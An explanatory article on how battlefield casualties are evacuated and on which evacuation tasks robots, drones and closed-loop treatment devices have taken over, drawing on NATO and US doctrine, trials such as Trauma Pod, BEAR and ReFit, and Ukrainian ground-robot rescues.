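# Autonomy and human oversight in battlefield medical robotics and casualty evacuation

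## How are the wounded evacuated in war, and which parts can machines take over?

Battlefield medical robotics is the use of machines to find, sort, carry and treat people wounded in war, with a medic directing the work from a distance or with no medic involved. The machines include cargo drones, body-worn sensors, devices that adjust a patient's treatment automatically, and unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which have no driver aboard and move under remote control or their own software. Armies want them mainly for places where a human rescuer would probably become the next casualty. But a medical machine can kill its patient by taking a wrong turn, misreading a pulse, or stopping in the open when its radio link fails. Armies therefore have to decide which of its actions need a human's approval, and the answer may differ for each part of the work.

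### From the point of injury to hospital

When a soldier is bleeding fast from a shrapnel wound in the thigh, the first person to treat him will be himself or whoever is nearest. In its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026), NATO accepts that medical staff will not always be at the point of injury, so it requires first aid training and basic equipment for every soldier. For this wound, the soldier or his helper applies a tourniquet, a band tightened around the limb until blood stops flowing, without asking anyone's permission.

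Evacuating the wounded involves both medical and tactical decisions. In *Casualty Assessment and Evacuation* (2018), a U.S. Army reference card for small units, the squad leader picks the extraction site and radios the evacuation request, one team leader chooses the route, and another sets up the casualty collection point, where the unit gathers its wounded. In U.S. practice, the senior soldier present decides, with the medic's advice, whether to request medical evacuation and how urgent to call it.

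The request then goes to controllers in operations centres, who have never seen the casualty. Medical evacuation vehicles and aircraft usually serve a whole region and do not answer to the unit on the ground. Under the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025), a guide for US special operations medics, the controllers launch or divert them by priority, so a helicopter on its way to our soldier can turn round for somebody worse off. If it does arrive, *Tactical Evacuation Care*, a set of US guidelines, recommends that the troops on the ground secure the pickup point and tell the crew, at a minimum, whether he is stable, what injuries they have found and what treatment he has had.

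From here he moves through what NATO calls "roles", which are levels of medical capability and not necessarily buildings:

- **Role 1** covers primary care, triage (sorting casualties by how urgently they need care when there are too few helpers), resuscitation and stabilisation, usually close to the fighting unit.
- **Role 2** adds surgery. Its most mobile form, Role 2 forward, does damage control surgery: the surgeon stops the bleeding and contamination and leaves the full repair for later. It has little room to hold patients, so they have to move on quickly.
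- **Role 3** is a deployed hospital with specialists and a CT scanner.
- **Role 4** is definitive care, normally in the patient's own country, including reconstruction, prosthetics and rehabilitation.

A patient can skip a role if his condition or the workload demands it. Clinicians decide his treatment at each stop, while a patient evacuation coordination cell, a staff office under the commander, arranges transport between stops. The commander also sets how long a patient may recover in the theatre of operations before going home. NATO makes clinical need the primary factor in care and evacuation, but makes the commander responsible for accepting the risk when the medical system cannot meet that need.

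### Casualty evacuation and medical evacuation

Soldiers often use the terms medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) and casualty evacuation (CASEVAC) interchangeably. MEDEVAC moves a wounded person in a dedicated medical vehicle with trained staff who provide en-route care, meaning monitoring and treatment during transport. CASEVAC uses whatever vehicle is available. *MEDEVAC vs. CASEVAC* (Winners) quotes US Army doctrine, which describes CASEVAC as movement on non-medical vehicles or aircraft "without en route medical care". In practice, someone may still treat the casualty on the way, but this isn't guaranteed.

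In a reservation to NATO's separate evacuation doctrine, the United States classes CASEVAC as a command responsibility and MEDEVAC as a medical one. The two also differ legally, because a vehicle borrowed for CASEVAC cannot display the red cross or the other protective emblems.

Machines do not fit neatly into these categories. A UGV carrying only a stretcher is plainly CASEVAC, but one with a monitor, a ventilator and a doctor watching the readings from twenty kilometres away is harder to classify. Nichols (2024), in *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation*, a survey for the US Defense Department, suggests "CASEVAC+" for transport with minor monitoring and finds no clear border between that and MEDEVAC. NATO's general definition of MEDEVAC requires supervision by trained and equipped personnel, which a remote doctor could arguably provide. Its definition of forward MEDEVAC requires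 medical personnel in the vehicle, which rules out a remote doctor. Forward MEDEVAC covers the leg from the point of injury to the first treatment facility, where armies most want to use robots.

### What kills the wounded, and how quickly

Military doctors concentrate on three causes of death that quick treatment can often prevent. The biggest is bleeding. The others are a blocked airway, which can follow a wound to the face or neck, and tension pneumothorax. This is a collapsed lung in which air leaks into the chest, cannot escape, and presses on the lung and heart. A medic relieves it by letting the air out through the chest wall, but must recognise it first. The *Chinese expert consensus on echelons treatment of thoracic injury in modern warfare* lists signs including increasingly laboured breathing, weak or missing breath sounds on the injured side, and swollen neck veins. A medic finds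 these signs by looking, listening and touching, and a machine would have to be designed to detect them.

The best-known figures on preventable death come from *Death on the battlefield (2001-2011)* (2012), in which an expert panel reviewed the records of 4,596 US combat deaths, mostly in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of these casualties, 87.3% died before reaching a medical treatment facility. The panel judged about three quarters of these early deaths unsurvivable and the other 976 potentially survivable. Bleeding accounted for 90.9% of the potentially survivable deaths.

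The location of the bleeding matters a great deal for robots. Of the fatal bleeds, 67.3% were in the trunk, 19.2% were at a junction such as the groin or armpit, and only 13.5% were in an arm or leg, where an ordinary tourniquet works. Most of these people needed a surgeon, or some way of controlling internal bleeding that a comrade with a first aid kit does not have. These percentages do not necessarily apply to other armies. Massive limb bleeding was the main preventable cause of death among Ukrainian soldiers in the earlier Donbas fighting, according to the *Comparison of the Effectiveness of the DNIPRO Gen 2 and SICH Tourniquets*.

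The "golden hour" is the idea that a badly wounded person has the best chance if advanced care begins within sixty minutes. In 2009 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered helicopter transport of critically injured troops within that time. Evidence for the exact threshold was thin for years. Shackelford, Del Junco and colleagues (2023), in *The Golden Hour of Casualty Care*, followed 5,269 US casualties who were alive when someone first requested evacuation. Those who reached a surgical team within an hour had a 66% lower risk of dying in the first day than those who got there later, after adjustment for age, year and severity of injury. The study is observational, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 86%, but the direction fits what doctors know about bleeding.

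In the same data, 68% of the 728 patients who died within thirty days died within one hour of injury, and 90% within four. A robot that arrives after six hours reaches only people whose wounds did not kill them quickly, so a high survival rate among its passengers is weak evidence that the robot saved them.

NATO plans around a timeline called 10-1-2(+2): bleeding control and basic first aid within ten minutes, emergency care such as early resuscitation within one hour, damage control surgery within two hours, and further specialist care within another two hours of travel after that surgery. Hungary recorded a reservation saying that its military doctors try to follow the doctrine but consider the timelines unachievable in a large, high-intensity war against a technically advanced enemy, and "very risky" as near-mandatory planning factors.

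### When nobody can come

The number of casualties is one reason to take Hungary's side. *Ground and Aeromedical Evacuation in the Era of Drone-Based Warfare* (Beely, 2026) puts the number of US wounded at about 23 a day in the worst month in Afghanistan and 48 a day in the worst month in Iraq, compared with an average of 400 to 600 wounded a day in Ukraine. Nichols reports that a US Army war game in 2023 produced more than 21,000 casualties in a week. Senior medical officers now talk of a "golden day", in which a field medic has to keep a casualty alive for at least 24 hours before evacuation.

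In military doctrine, prolonged care means looking after a patient for longer than planned because evacuation, or the capacity for it, has run out. NATO wants planners to prepare for it as a contingency but not rely on it. The wait can cause further injury, because a tourniquet that saves a life in the first ten minutes also starves the limb of blood, and after enough hours the tissue dies. In *Drones hunt medics—so Ukraine sends robots that can’t be killed*, Douglas Davis, an American radiologist who volunteers in Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that this kind of harm from delayed evacuation was the main reason many of the wounded lost limbs.

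Drones are the other reason. Near the front in Ukraine, small aircraft with cameras watch the ground almost constantly, and first-person-view drones (FPVs), which a pilot steers into the target through an onboard camera, can attack whatever moves. Ambulances are especially vulnerable because they have to stop at a particular spot and wait while people carry a stretcher to them, which puts the crew, the bearers and the patient all in one place. Armour has not solved the problem. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, calls evacuation from the battlefield by any armoured vehicle "practically impossible". Planners don't expect the red cross to give much protection either, and NATO rates attacks on medical facilities as highly probable even in the rear.

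A commander may have to risk four healthy people to fetch one wounded person, and may reasonably refuse. Ukrainian units already use unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) for the first few kilometres because they keep the driver and the medic out of danger. The casualty is still exposed, lying alone on a slow vehicle that drones can see.

### Seven jobs, not one

"Autonomous evacuation" covers at least seven separate abilities, and a machine can be good at one and useless at another.

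| Function | Who does it in a crewed evacuation | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Comrades or a search party | Spot a person who may be motionless or under cover |
| Assessing | A comrade, then a medic | Measure bleeding, breathing and pulse, and notice changes |
| Prioritising | The medic and senior soldier, then controllers | Rank casualties against each other and the transport available |
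| Loading | Stretcher bearers | Lift an unconscious adult without making the injuries worse |
| Driving or flying | A driver or pilot | Choose a route, avoid hazards and keep the ride tolerable |
| Treating | Comrades, medics and surgeons | Stop bleeding, open an airway, relieve a collapsed lung, give fluids or drugs |
| Handing over | The evacuation crew | Deliver the patient with a record of injuries, treatment and changes on the way |

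Engineers have put most of their effort into the vehicle. Nichols lists identifying, retrieving and loading casualties with an autonomous vehicle among the significant problems still unsolved in 2024. A UGV that can drive itself to a soldier who is alone and unconscious cannot evacuate him unless it can also pick him up.

Even the driving is not fully solved, because a casualty needs a gentler ride than cargo does. Medical staff seldom choose the vehicle, and most candidates were originally built to carry cargo or for general military use. Some researchers want a "patient-on-board" button that would switch such a vehicle into a gentler mode once a casualty is loaded, though a person or an automated system would still have to activate it.

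### Who is in control

Each function can be divided between the machine and a remote supervisor, the operator or clinician with authority over the machine, in three broad ways. In teleoperation, the supervisor controls the machine's every movement, as with a remote-controlled car. In supervised autonomy, the machine acts by itself while the supervisor watches and can intervene. In full autonomy, the machine acts with no human watching or ready to intervene.

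These labels apply to functions, and applying one to a whole vehicle is usually misleading. A NATO group's criteria for unmanned aircraft carrying casualties, which Nichols reproduces, call for a remote pilot in flight but autonomous take-off and landing, so the level changes twice in a single trip. Or suppose two soldiers load a patient by hand onto a UGV, which an operator then steers by camera while an onboard device adjusts the patient's oxygen and a doctor watches the readings. The loading involves no robotics, the driving is teleoperation, and the oxygen control is supervised autonomy. MTEC's *Autonomous Care, Robotics and Evacuation*, an overview from a US military medical technology consortium, describes devices that manage bleeding, breathing and circulation either autonomously or under a remote clinician's supervision, so the same device can operate at different levels at different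 times.

Human medics already work at something like these levels. NATO allows emergency care before hospital under telehealth supervision, where a clinician advises remotely, or under standing orders, which tell medics in advance what they may do without asking. The machine equivalent of a standing order is pre-delegated authority, which is advance permission to take a specified action under specified conditions.

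Any system that relies on a remote human depends on the connection. Latency is the delay between the remote person's movement and when they see its effect. At 10 kilometres an hour, a UGV with half a second of latency travels about 1.4 metres before its operator sees the result of turning the wheel. A remote surgeon working near an artery has a far smaller margin for error.

Link loss is a complete interruption of the connection, whether from jamming, terrain or a broken radio. Nichols expects, almost as a matter of course, that military operations will lose all connectivity at some time and place. A UGV that stops when this happens leaves its passenger in view of the drones. If it carries on under whatever fallback behaviour its designers have set, it moves from supervised to full autonomy without anyone choosing that at the time.

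## What medical robots have armies tried to build?

The US military has worked on autonomous casualty care on and off since about 2003. Nichols traces the first projects to DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. About ten years later, the Army's Telemedicine and Advanced Technology Research Center (TATRC) took up the work, with NATO closely involved. Money and interest seem to have declined by the end of the 2010s, then returned around 2020 and grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Over the same years, the projects became less ambitious. The first big project aimed to perform surgery with no staff in the room. The vehicle the US Army asked for in April 2026 has to carry supplies forward and drive two casualties back to a collection point.

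### An operating room with no staff

Trauma Pod grew out of work that Rick Satava, an Army surgeon, began at DARPA in the 1990s. *Trauma Pod*, a university project page from UMBC ebiquity, describes the end goal as a unit small enough for a ground or air vehicle to carry, in which a distant surgeon would operate through robotic arms with no medical staff on site. The unit was meant to stabilise soldiers within minutes of injury and keep treating them during transport. The first phase aimed only to perform one complete unmanned procedure inside a fixed facility.

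The team assembled its surgical cell, in which the patient was the only human, at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. A modified da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot whose arms copy the hand movements of a surgeon sitting at a console, stood at the centre. Other machines did the nurses' work. A robotic scrub nurse changed the surgeon's instruments, and automatic systems delivered supplies and counted them, as nurses do to make sure nothing is left inside the patient. *Trauma Pod* (2009), the project's own paper, reports that the machines changed tools and delivered supplies at least as fast as human nurses.

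The engineers automated the assistants' work and left every cut to the surgeon. This was sensible because a wrong cut can kill, while passing a clamp is repetitive and a fumble usually causes a delay of only a few seconds.

The demonstration showed that robots can replace the people standing around a surgeon, at least for selected procedures in a laboratory. Belfiore (2008), who visited the laboratory while writing a book about DARPA, dates the demonstration to 2007. In *Surgery as Word Processing*, he thinks it gave an unqualified yes to whether a robotic system can treat wounded soldiers on the battlefield. That is much too generous, because the patient was a phantom, an artificial body that needs no anaesthetic and cannot die. The cell was also in a building in California, so the demonstration did not test it in a moving vehicle or over a jammed radio link.

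No army has fielded the full system. Moving from a fixed room to something that fits in a vehicle is a large step, and a smaller system would still depend on the link. If the link failed halfway through an operation, nobody in the room could close the patient's incision.

### Picking somebody up

The Battlefield Extraction-Assist Robot (BEAR), which Vecna Robotics built with some TATRC funding, was designed to retrieve wounded soldiers from the battlefield so they could be treated. It had hydraulic arms for scooping up a person, wheels for flat ground, and tracked "legs" for rough ground. Bigge's *National Museum of Health and Medicine Acquires Prototype Casualty Evacuation Robots* gives its capacity as 500 pounds (about 227 kilograms), which is more than enough for a soldier in full kit. In the company's tests, a prototype carried a human-size dummy for nearly an hour, according to Scientific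 American's *Save Me Robo Bear*. Vecna also gave the robot a face intended to calm the person it was carrying.

*Medical Robotic Technologies Take a Step Closer to the Battlefield* (Ruppert, 2010) describes how soldiers at Fort Benning, Georgia, spent about a year testing two ways of controlling BEAR, with a glove that tracked the wearer's hand movements and with a special grip on a rifle. Both were meant to let a soldier steer the robot to a casualty while doing other tasks. BEAR was therefore teleoperated, and its operator might be under fire. However, sliding two steel arms under a limp body in a ditch without twisting the neck seems to need a person's full attention.

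The main difficulty was handling an injured person safely, rather than lifting the weight. Carrying a dummy for an hour shows that the robot's arms and balance system hold up, but it is weak evidence about whether the robot could lift a badly injured person without making the injuries worse. A dummy does not have a broken spine or a tourniquet that can catch on something, and it does not struggle or scream when a machine grabs it.

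BEAR went to the US military's medical museum in 2017, along with a very early research prototype of another evacuation robot. Later ground trials mostly tested carrying casualties. In June 2021, a US Marine played a casualty on the Expeditionary Modular Autonomous Vehicle, a cargo-type UGV, at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina. Nichols reports that in the British Army's Project Theseus, a UGV from the engineering company Horiba Mira brought a dummy back to a command station. In June 2020, Russia's defence ministry awarded a $3.6 million contract to develop robots that would remove casualties from the battlefield.

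The trial with the clearest benefit to real patients used an autonomous golf cart. In 2016 it began taking injured soldiers from their barracks to medical appointments at what was then Fort Bragg, North Carolina. After the Army expanded the scheme in 2018, missed and late appointments fell significantly. However, the passengers were well enough to keep appointments, and the cart did not operate under fire.

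### What a passenger can bear alone

An aircraft avoids the mud, the mines and the worst of the jolting, but a small drone has no room for anyone to look after the casualty. In 2012 NATO published a report by its research group HFM-184 on safe-ride standards for casualty evacuation by unmanned aircraft. The group expected such evacuations to begin as soon as cargo drones or optionally piloted aircraft reached the battlefield, and wanted NATO and its members to be ready. It considered the flights ethically, legally, clinically and operationally permissible, provided they did not increase the relative risk to the casualty.

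Whether a flight meets that condition depends on the alternative. Suppose a soldier with a stomach wound has a 40% chance of dying if he waits for a crewed vehicle after dark, and a 25% chance if a drone takes him now, including the risk that the enemy shoots it down. The drone flight clearly meets the condition. For a soldier with a broken ankle, who can safely wait until night, the same flight would be much more dangerous than waiting. If a staffed helicopter could come within the hour, a drone would rarely be the safer choice for either soldier. Someone therefore has to judge each patient's case at the time, estimating risks for which there are hardly any data.

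The flight itself can injure a casualty. Someone who has lost a lot of blood is less able to compensate for physical stress, so forces that a healthy passenger would barely notice may matter. If he lies with his head towards the front of the aircraft, hard forward acceleration shifts blood away from his brain and towards his feet. If he lies the other way round, the same acceleration raises the pressure in his head, which is bad for someone with a brain injury. Vibration is painful with broken bones and can disturb a fresh clot. It also shakes the sensors, so their readings tend to be least reliable in the roughest part of the flight. Altitude is a problem for chest wounds because air trapped in the chest expands by about a fifth in an unpressurised climb from sea level to 1,500 metres.

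No single limit on acceleration or vibration can cover every case, because the tolerable level depends on the direction of the force, how long it lasts, the frequency of the vibration, and where the passenger is hurt. A drone flight gentle enough for a man with a shattered leg could be too rough for a man with an unstable neck.

Monitoring only partly makes up for the missing attendant. A remote doctor who sees a patient's oxygen level falling can warn the hospital or perhaps divert the aircraft, but cannot clear the patient's airway. Unattended flight therefore suits casualties who can breathe on their own and whose bleeding is already under control. It might still be the least bad choice for others, but monitoring may do little to prevent their deaths.

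### Aircraft that carried mannequins

The DP-14, a small unmanned helicopter, has little room for a casualty. Nichols gives it a useful load of 430 pounds (195 kilograms) and an internal cargo bay of 23 cubic feet, a little over six feet long. If the bay's cross-section is square, it measures at most about 60 by 60 centimetres. A casualty could lie inside, perhaps with a small monitor, but nobody could reach him until someone opened the bay.

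Israel's Cormorant, whose lifting rotors are inside its body, has flown with cargo and a medical training mannequin. The British Army used another cargo drone, Malloy Aeronautics' T-400, to carry a mannequin representing an injured person at Portsmouth Naval Base in 2022. Malloy and its parent company BAE Systems have since been designing a larger drone, the electric T-650. According to *Unmanned systems seen as future of battlefield casualty evacuation* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024), it would lift up to 300 kilograms, and BAE wants its casualty pod to protect and care for patients as well as transport them. When the companies showed the T-650 at an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2024, the pod was a full-sized concept with a dummy on a stretcher inside, and BAE had not set a date for a first prototype.

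Lifting power is no longer much of an obstacle for these machines. A soldier in body armour, a stretcher and a monitor might weigh 130 or 140 kilograms together, although a protective pod would add to that. The flights have not tested how a passenger would fare. Flying a mannequin shows that the load fits and the aircraft stays balanced, but without instruments in the mannequin it cannot show whether the ride would have been bearable.

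The US military took a different approach and automated an aircraft that already carries patients. ALIAS, a DARPA-funded system that uses technology from the helicopter maker Sikorsky, can convert existing aircraft to fly themselves. It is meant to support a whole mission from take-off to landing, even when something on the aircraft breaks. During Project Convergence 2022, a large US military exercise, an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona carried medical supplies and a simulated casualty that was monitored remotely.

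A Black Hawk has a proper cabin, so a medic could fly with the patient even with no pilots on board. That would solve most of the clinical problems of unattended flight, but it would put a medic back in danger. Gosselin-Malo notes that drones and air defences have made it increasingly hard for crewed helicopters to fly rescue missions in Ukraine without the enemy detecting or attacking them. A helicopter without pilots is just as easy to see and hit, though fewer people would die if it crashed.

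Similar trials have taken place at sea. In February 2023 the US Navy used an unmanned boat, the T38 Devil Ray, to take a medical mannequin from a ship to shore during an exercise in the Middle East.

### Trauma care in a rucksack

All these vehicles would be more useful with a system aboard that could treat the patient, which TRACIR, short for "TRAuma Care In a Rucksack", was meant to do. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pitt, CMU Receive Department of Defense Contracts To Create Autonomous Robotic Trauma Care System* (2019) announced four-year contracts worth more than $7.2 million for Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. Artur Dubrawski, who led the Carnegie Mellon side, imagined a backpack that a rescuer could throw down next to a wounded soldier. It would open by itself, crawl on top of him, take his vital signs and start treatment.

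The researchers have most convincingly tested a much narrower part, a program called ReFit that decides how much blood, fluid and medication a bleeding patient should get and runs the pumps that deliver them. This is closed-loop control, in which a device measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment toward a set target without a human command each time. *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport of an animal hemorrhagic shock model* (Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes testing ReFit on anaesthetised pigs with a cut liver.

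ReFit takes an average arterial pressure below 60 mmHg and a heart rate above 110 beats a minute as signs that the patient needs resuscitation. It first gives 250 millilitres of whole blood, then calcium, then another 250 millilitres of blood if the patient is still unstable. After that it works in fifteen-minute cycles of five minutes to treat, five to let the body settle, and five to measure again.

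How much fluid to give depends on the pulse pressure, which is the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in a heartbeat. In a patient on a ventilator, pulse pressure rises and falls with each breath, and a big swing suggests that the heart would pump more if it had more fluid to work with. ReFit calculates the swing over twenty seconds:

pulse pressure variation = (largest pulse pressure − smallest pulse pressure) ÷ average pulse pressure

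| Pulse pressure variation | Fluid given, per kg of body weight |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | None |
| 10% to under 30% | 5 ml |
| 30% to under 50% | 8 ml |
| 50% or more | 10 ml |

A 30-kilogram pig whose pulse pressure swings between 28 and 40 mmHg around an average of 34 has a variation of about 35% and gets 240 millilitres of fluid. The team says it chose the dose steps arbitrarily, within the range that doctors usually give. If blood pressure is still too low after the first dose of fluid, the program starts norepinephrine, which tightens the blood vessels, and adjusts the dose in small steps.

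All twelve pigs that received this treatment were alive and stable three hours after the injury. Eight stayed in the laboratory. The other four travelled by helicopter, two of them after half an hour in an ambulance, and stabilised in about the same time as the laboratory group. Two medical safety officers flew with them to watch vital signs and top up anaesthetic if necessary, but did not interfere with ReFit. Of three untreated pigs, two died within an hour and the third was still in shock at the end.

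The result is impressive, but some of the difference in survival probably comes from surgical packing rather than the software. People had packed the livers of the twelve treated pigs with surgical pads and closed their abdomens before ReFit started, while the untreated pigs got no packing. The bleeding did not stop completely, and most of the treated animals needed continuous support, often in rising doses. Carnegie Mellon University's *Autonomous Trauma Care Extends ‘Golden Hour’ for Saving Lives* describes the golden hour as nearly quadrupled, which is a lot to conclude from twelve pigs with packed livers. Most fatal bleeds in the US combat data were in the trunk, so the team chose the right kind of wound. But packing a liver requires opening the abdomen, which isn't practical in a trench.

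Humans also did the preparation, which included putting a line into an artery in the groin so that ReFit could read the blood pressure, putting another into a neck vein for the drugs, and setting up the ventilator. The pig experiments did not test the abilities a rucksack would need to do all this by itself.

The most instructive event occurred as the crew moved the third travelling pig out of the ambulance. The cable carrying its blood pressure signal accidentally came loose, and ReFit froze. The prototype had no alarms, so nobody noticed the problem for ten minutes, and restarting the system after fixing the plug took another fifteen. For those 25 minutes, the norepinephrine pump kept running at its last setting with no blood pressure signal to guide it. When the signal came back, the pig's pressure was above target. ReFit then reduced the drug as intended, and the pig survived. Holding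 the last dose may often be a better fallback than stopping the drug abruptly, but excess pressure can worsen bleeding in a patient with a torn blood vessel.

The fourth pig's treatment showed how literally ReFit follows its rules. The pig responded so well to the first bag of blood that the program classified it as stable for 45 minutes. When it needed help again, the rules allowed only salt solution, not a second bag of blood. A doctor might well have chosen blood, which carries oxygen and helps clotting, unlike salt solution.

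### What the US Army asked for in 2026

On 15 April 2026 the US Army's office for mission autonomy invited companies to propose an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) for what it calls the "last tactical mile", the stretch just behind the front line where the enemy is almost always watching. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches CASEVAC drone program to evacuate wounded under fire* (2026), the vehicle must carry at least two casualties from the point of injury to a casualty collection point without harming them further. It must also keep a rifle platoon or company headquarters supplied during long operations. Its cargo area must be modular, with power and data connections, so that the vehicle can change roles quickly.

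Using the same vehicle to take supplies forward and bring the wounded back makes sense, because a vehicle that does only one of these jobs travels half its distance empty. A combined vehicle is also easier to justify buying, since a platoon needs water and ammunition every day but should need an ambulance much less often. However, the wounded may have a rougher ride.

The Army wants the vehicle to find its way on and off roads when satellite navigation is unavailable or jammed. A UGV must then estimate its position from sources such as cameras, laser scanners, motion sensors and wheel rotation. Small errors add up, and a vehicle that misjudges its heading by one degree will be about 17 metres off course after a kilometre, enough to miss a cleared lane through a minefield. The vehicle can correct this drift by recognising landmarks, but shelling and snow change them.

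The Army requires teleoperation, autonomous navigation and communication beyond line of sight. The vehicle must also emit as few detectable signals as possible, especially on the final approach to the troops. These requirements conflict because a remote driver needs a steady stream of video, and the enemy could detect any transmission. The vehicle would emit the least over the last few hundred metres if it drove itself, which is probably one reason the Army wants both teleoperation and autonomous navigation. The supervisor may therefore lose sight of the vehicle because transmission was stopped deliberately, as well as because of jamming.

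Defence Blog reads the request as a sign that the Army is ready to move from experiments towards fielding. That may be right, since companies had only thirteen days to submit their first proposals and the contracts will be at a fixed price, which favours firms that already have a working vehicle to adapt. But the Army is still only asking for proposals and is far from having a fleet. The published requirements also cover only transport, with no treatment on the way and no means for the vehicle to pick up casualties.

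### Why so little reached the field

Loading is the best-documented obstacle, and Nichols still counted it as unsolved in 2024. The pig experiments suggest that it is a medical problem as well as a mechanical one. Trained staff, working indoors, moved the four travelling pigs, all sedated, from the operating table to a stretcher in about five minutes, and Pinsky and colleagues recorded a temporary fall in blood pressure in every one. A robot lifting a casualty in mud would probably be rougher, and someone would have to decide how much harm from lifting is acceptable to get the casualty under cover.

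Another documented obstacle is the lack of an agreed rule on when a casualty may travel unsupervised. Nichols lists this among the main open problems, along with adapting vehicles not designed for patients. He adds that researchers have only recently begun to study how units would use such machines. Commanders cannot use a vehicle until someone decides which patients should ride in it, but engineers can finish one without that decision, which helps to explain the long run of successful demonstrations with mannequins.

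The evidence on cost is thin. The figures for TRACIR and the Russian contract are development budgets, not the price an army would pay for a working unit. BEAR's hydraulic arms and Trauma Pod's roomful of robots were surely expensive, but it is only a guess that cost ended the projects.

Certification is also more a predicted obstacle than a documented cause of failure, because most of these machines never got far enough to face it. A regulator would be unlikely to approve TRACIR as tested, because its drug pump can lose its sensor without sounding an alarm. DARPA has meanwhile funded the Triage Challenge, a competition in finding and assessing casualties, where a machine can be useful without touching anyone.

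No single US office is clearly responsible for autonomous evacuation either. The work is spread across medical departments and the offices for ground combat vehicles, aviation, logistics and ships. It is reasonable to infer that this has slowed fielding, given how often interest has lapsed. The request for the 2026 vehicle came from an autonomy office. The vehicle falls under casualty evacuation, which US doctrine makes a command responsibility, but medical staff would still have to say which patients are too ill to ride in it alone.

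## How well do robots and drones evacuate the wounded in Ukraine?

Ukrainian units began evacuating the wounded on remote-controlled vehicles before they had a robot that could lift a casualty or any agreed rules on who may travel alone. Soldiers load the wounded by hand, and commanders accept that many of the vehicles will not come back. The vehicles have rescued people whom no crew could have reached, and they keep crews out of danger. It is much harder to say how often these evacuations succeed, because Ukrainian officials publish mission totals and rescue stories but no success rate.

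### A mission from start to finish

Ukrainska Pravda's *Two wounded Ukrainian soldiers rescued from right under Russians' noses* (2025) describes a mission that a reporter watched in full from the control room of the First Separate Medical Battalion in November 2025. The battalion, an experimental unit that builds its own evacuation robots, fetched two men, one after the other, from a dugout close to Russian positions in the Donbas.

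The men were wounded in the morning, but the battalion's commander, Asan Charukhov, scheduled the evacuation for late evening. His staff needed the day to plan. Units also avoid driving UGVs in daylight because drone pilots spot them easily, according to The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*. One of the men had worn a tourniquet since 08:30, so the delay put his limb at risk.

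The planners used Delta, a digital battlefield map on which Ukrainian forces mark mines, debris, mud, wire and "waiting" drones, which sit beside a road until something drives past. They plotted a route of about 20 kilometres each way that avoided the big open roads. Charukhov assumed that the Russians would eventually see the robot and tried to delay this, since they need only 10 to 15 minutes to spot it and reach it with an FPV drone. The operators watched video of an earlier run along a similar route and memorised the landmarks.

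The robot was a MAUL, a four-wheeled vehicle with a petrol or diesel engine like a quad bike's and an armoured capsule for one person. One operator drove it from the control room, with a delay of about a quarter of a second. In that time the robot travels about a metre at its usual 15 kilometres an hour, and nearly three metres at 40 kilometres an hour, its top speed that night, so the operator had to steer for where it was about to be. One navigator told him which side of the road to keep to and where to slow down, while another called out each waypoint. He drove around every stone and bottle in case it was a mine.

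A small Mavic drone flew ahead to show the way, but Russian jamming kept it from helping for most of the journey. That left the operator with a blurred picture from the robot's own camera. When the link dropped, the team had to stop and wait for it to come back.

Ukrainian evacuation robots are typically remote-controlled, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine Pulls Off Six Drone-Led Evacuations in 24 Hours on the Frontline*. Operators may keep driving even when they cannot see the road. ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) reports that a crew from the 47th Mechanized Brigade steered a UGV "blindly by coordinates" in rain and fog to three wounded men and brought them all out.

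Robots reduce soldiers' exposure to fire more than they reduce the number of people needed. In ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025), a squad leader in the medical battalion says that the MAUL robot replaces an evacuation crew of four but takes three to six people to control. The November mission also involved a radio operator, dispatchers, a jamming unit, the Mavic pilot, the robot's chief engineer on the line, and someone recording mistakes. The first driver was exhausted after three hours and had to be relieved.

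### Getting the casualty aboard

People still load the wounded by hand, a problem the US projects never solved. In the November mission, comrades who had been giving first aid put each man into the capsule. They put the second man in the wrong way round, with his head at the narrow end, no pillow, and the radio by his feet. As they closed the lid, an FPV drone exploded just above the robot. The loaders dived into a ditch and escaped with light injuries. Using the robot kept an ambulance crew out of danger, but people still had to come into the open to load it.

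Getting a wounded soldier to the robot can be a separate operation. Before one of the early robot evacuations, soldiers gave a man first aid and dragged him to a nearby dugout to wait for the robot. Vivdych (2026), in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot*, describes a soldier who needed more than a litre of blood at his position before he could travel. Drones flew the blood in. A monowheel, presumably a one-wheeled stretcher that people push, then took him towards the robot, which carried him 14 kilometres. In the fog rescue, one man could not move unaided, another could walk only with help, and the third was lightly wounded and coordinated the loading.

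Comfort on the way back varies a lot. MAUL's engine warms the capsule, which helps people who have lost blood, but the second man in November said he was burning up. The radio lets the team calm a passenger who might otherwise panic and try to climb out. Many other casualties have travelled on open carts, wrapped in bulletproof blankets. One soldier told CNN that his cart had no suspension, and that the bumps shook his almost severed foot loose until it dragged on the ground and a comrade noticed and picked it up.

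Casualties receive little treatment on the way. A UGV may have to stop near another Ukrainian position if its passenger needs urgent care, according to Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*. At the end of the route, soldiers move the casualty into a crewed vehicle, which in November was an armoured Hiurza waiting in a relatively safe spot. The handover is also dangerous. On the first run, a dispatcher saw a Russian FPV drone a kilometre from the handover point, but it disappeared.

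Both men survived. The first lost a limb, and surgeons saved the second man's arm. People made every important decision, including Charukhov's to go back for the second man after soldiers reported more Russian drones in the sky. Some of his team argued about whether that was right. He answered that by the next day there might be mines on the road or nobody left to save.

### Thirty-three days with a tourniquet

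The best-known robot rescue took place in October 2025. Maksym, a soldier from the 22nd Mechanized Brigade, was hiding near Toretsk with a shattered foot and a tourniquet on his leg. Aerial drones brought him food and water, according to *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army's magazine, *Soldier*.

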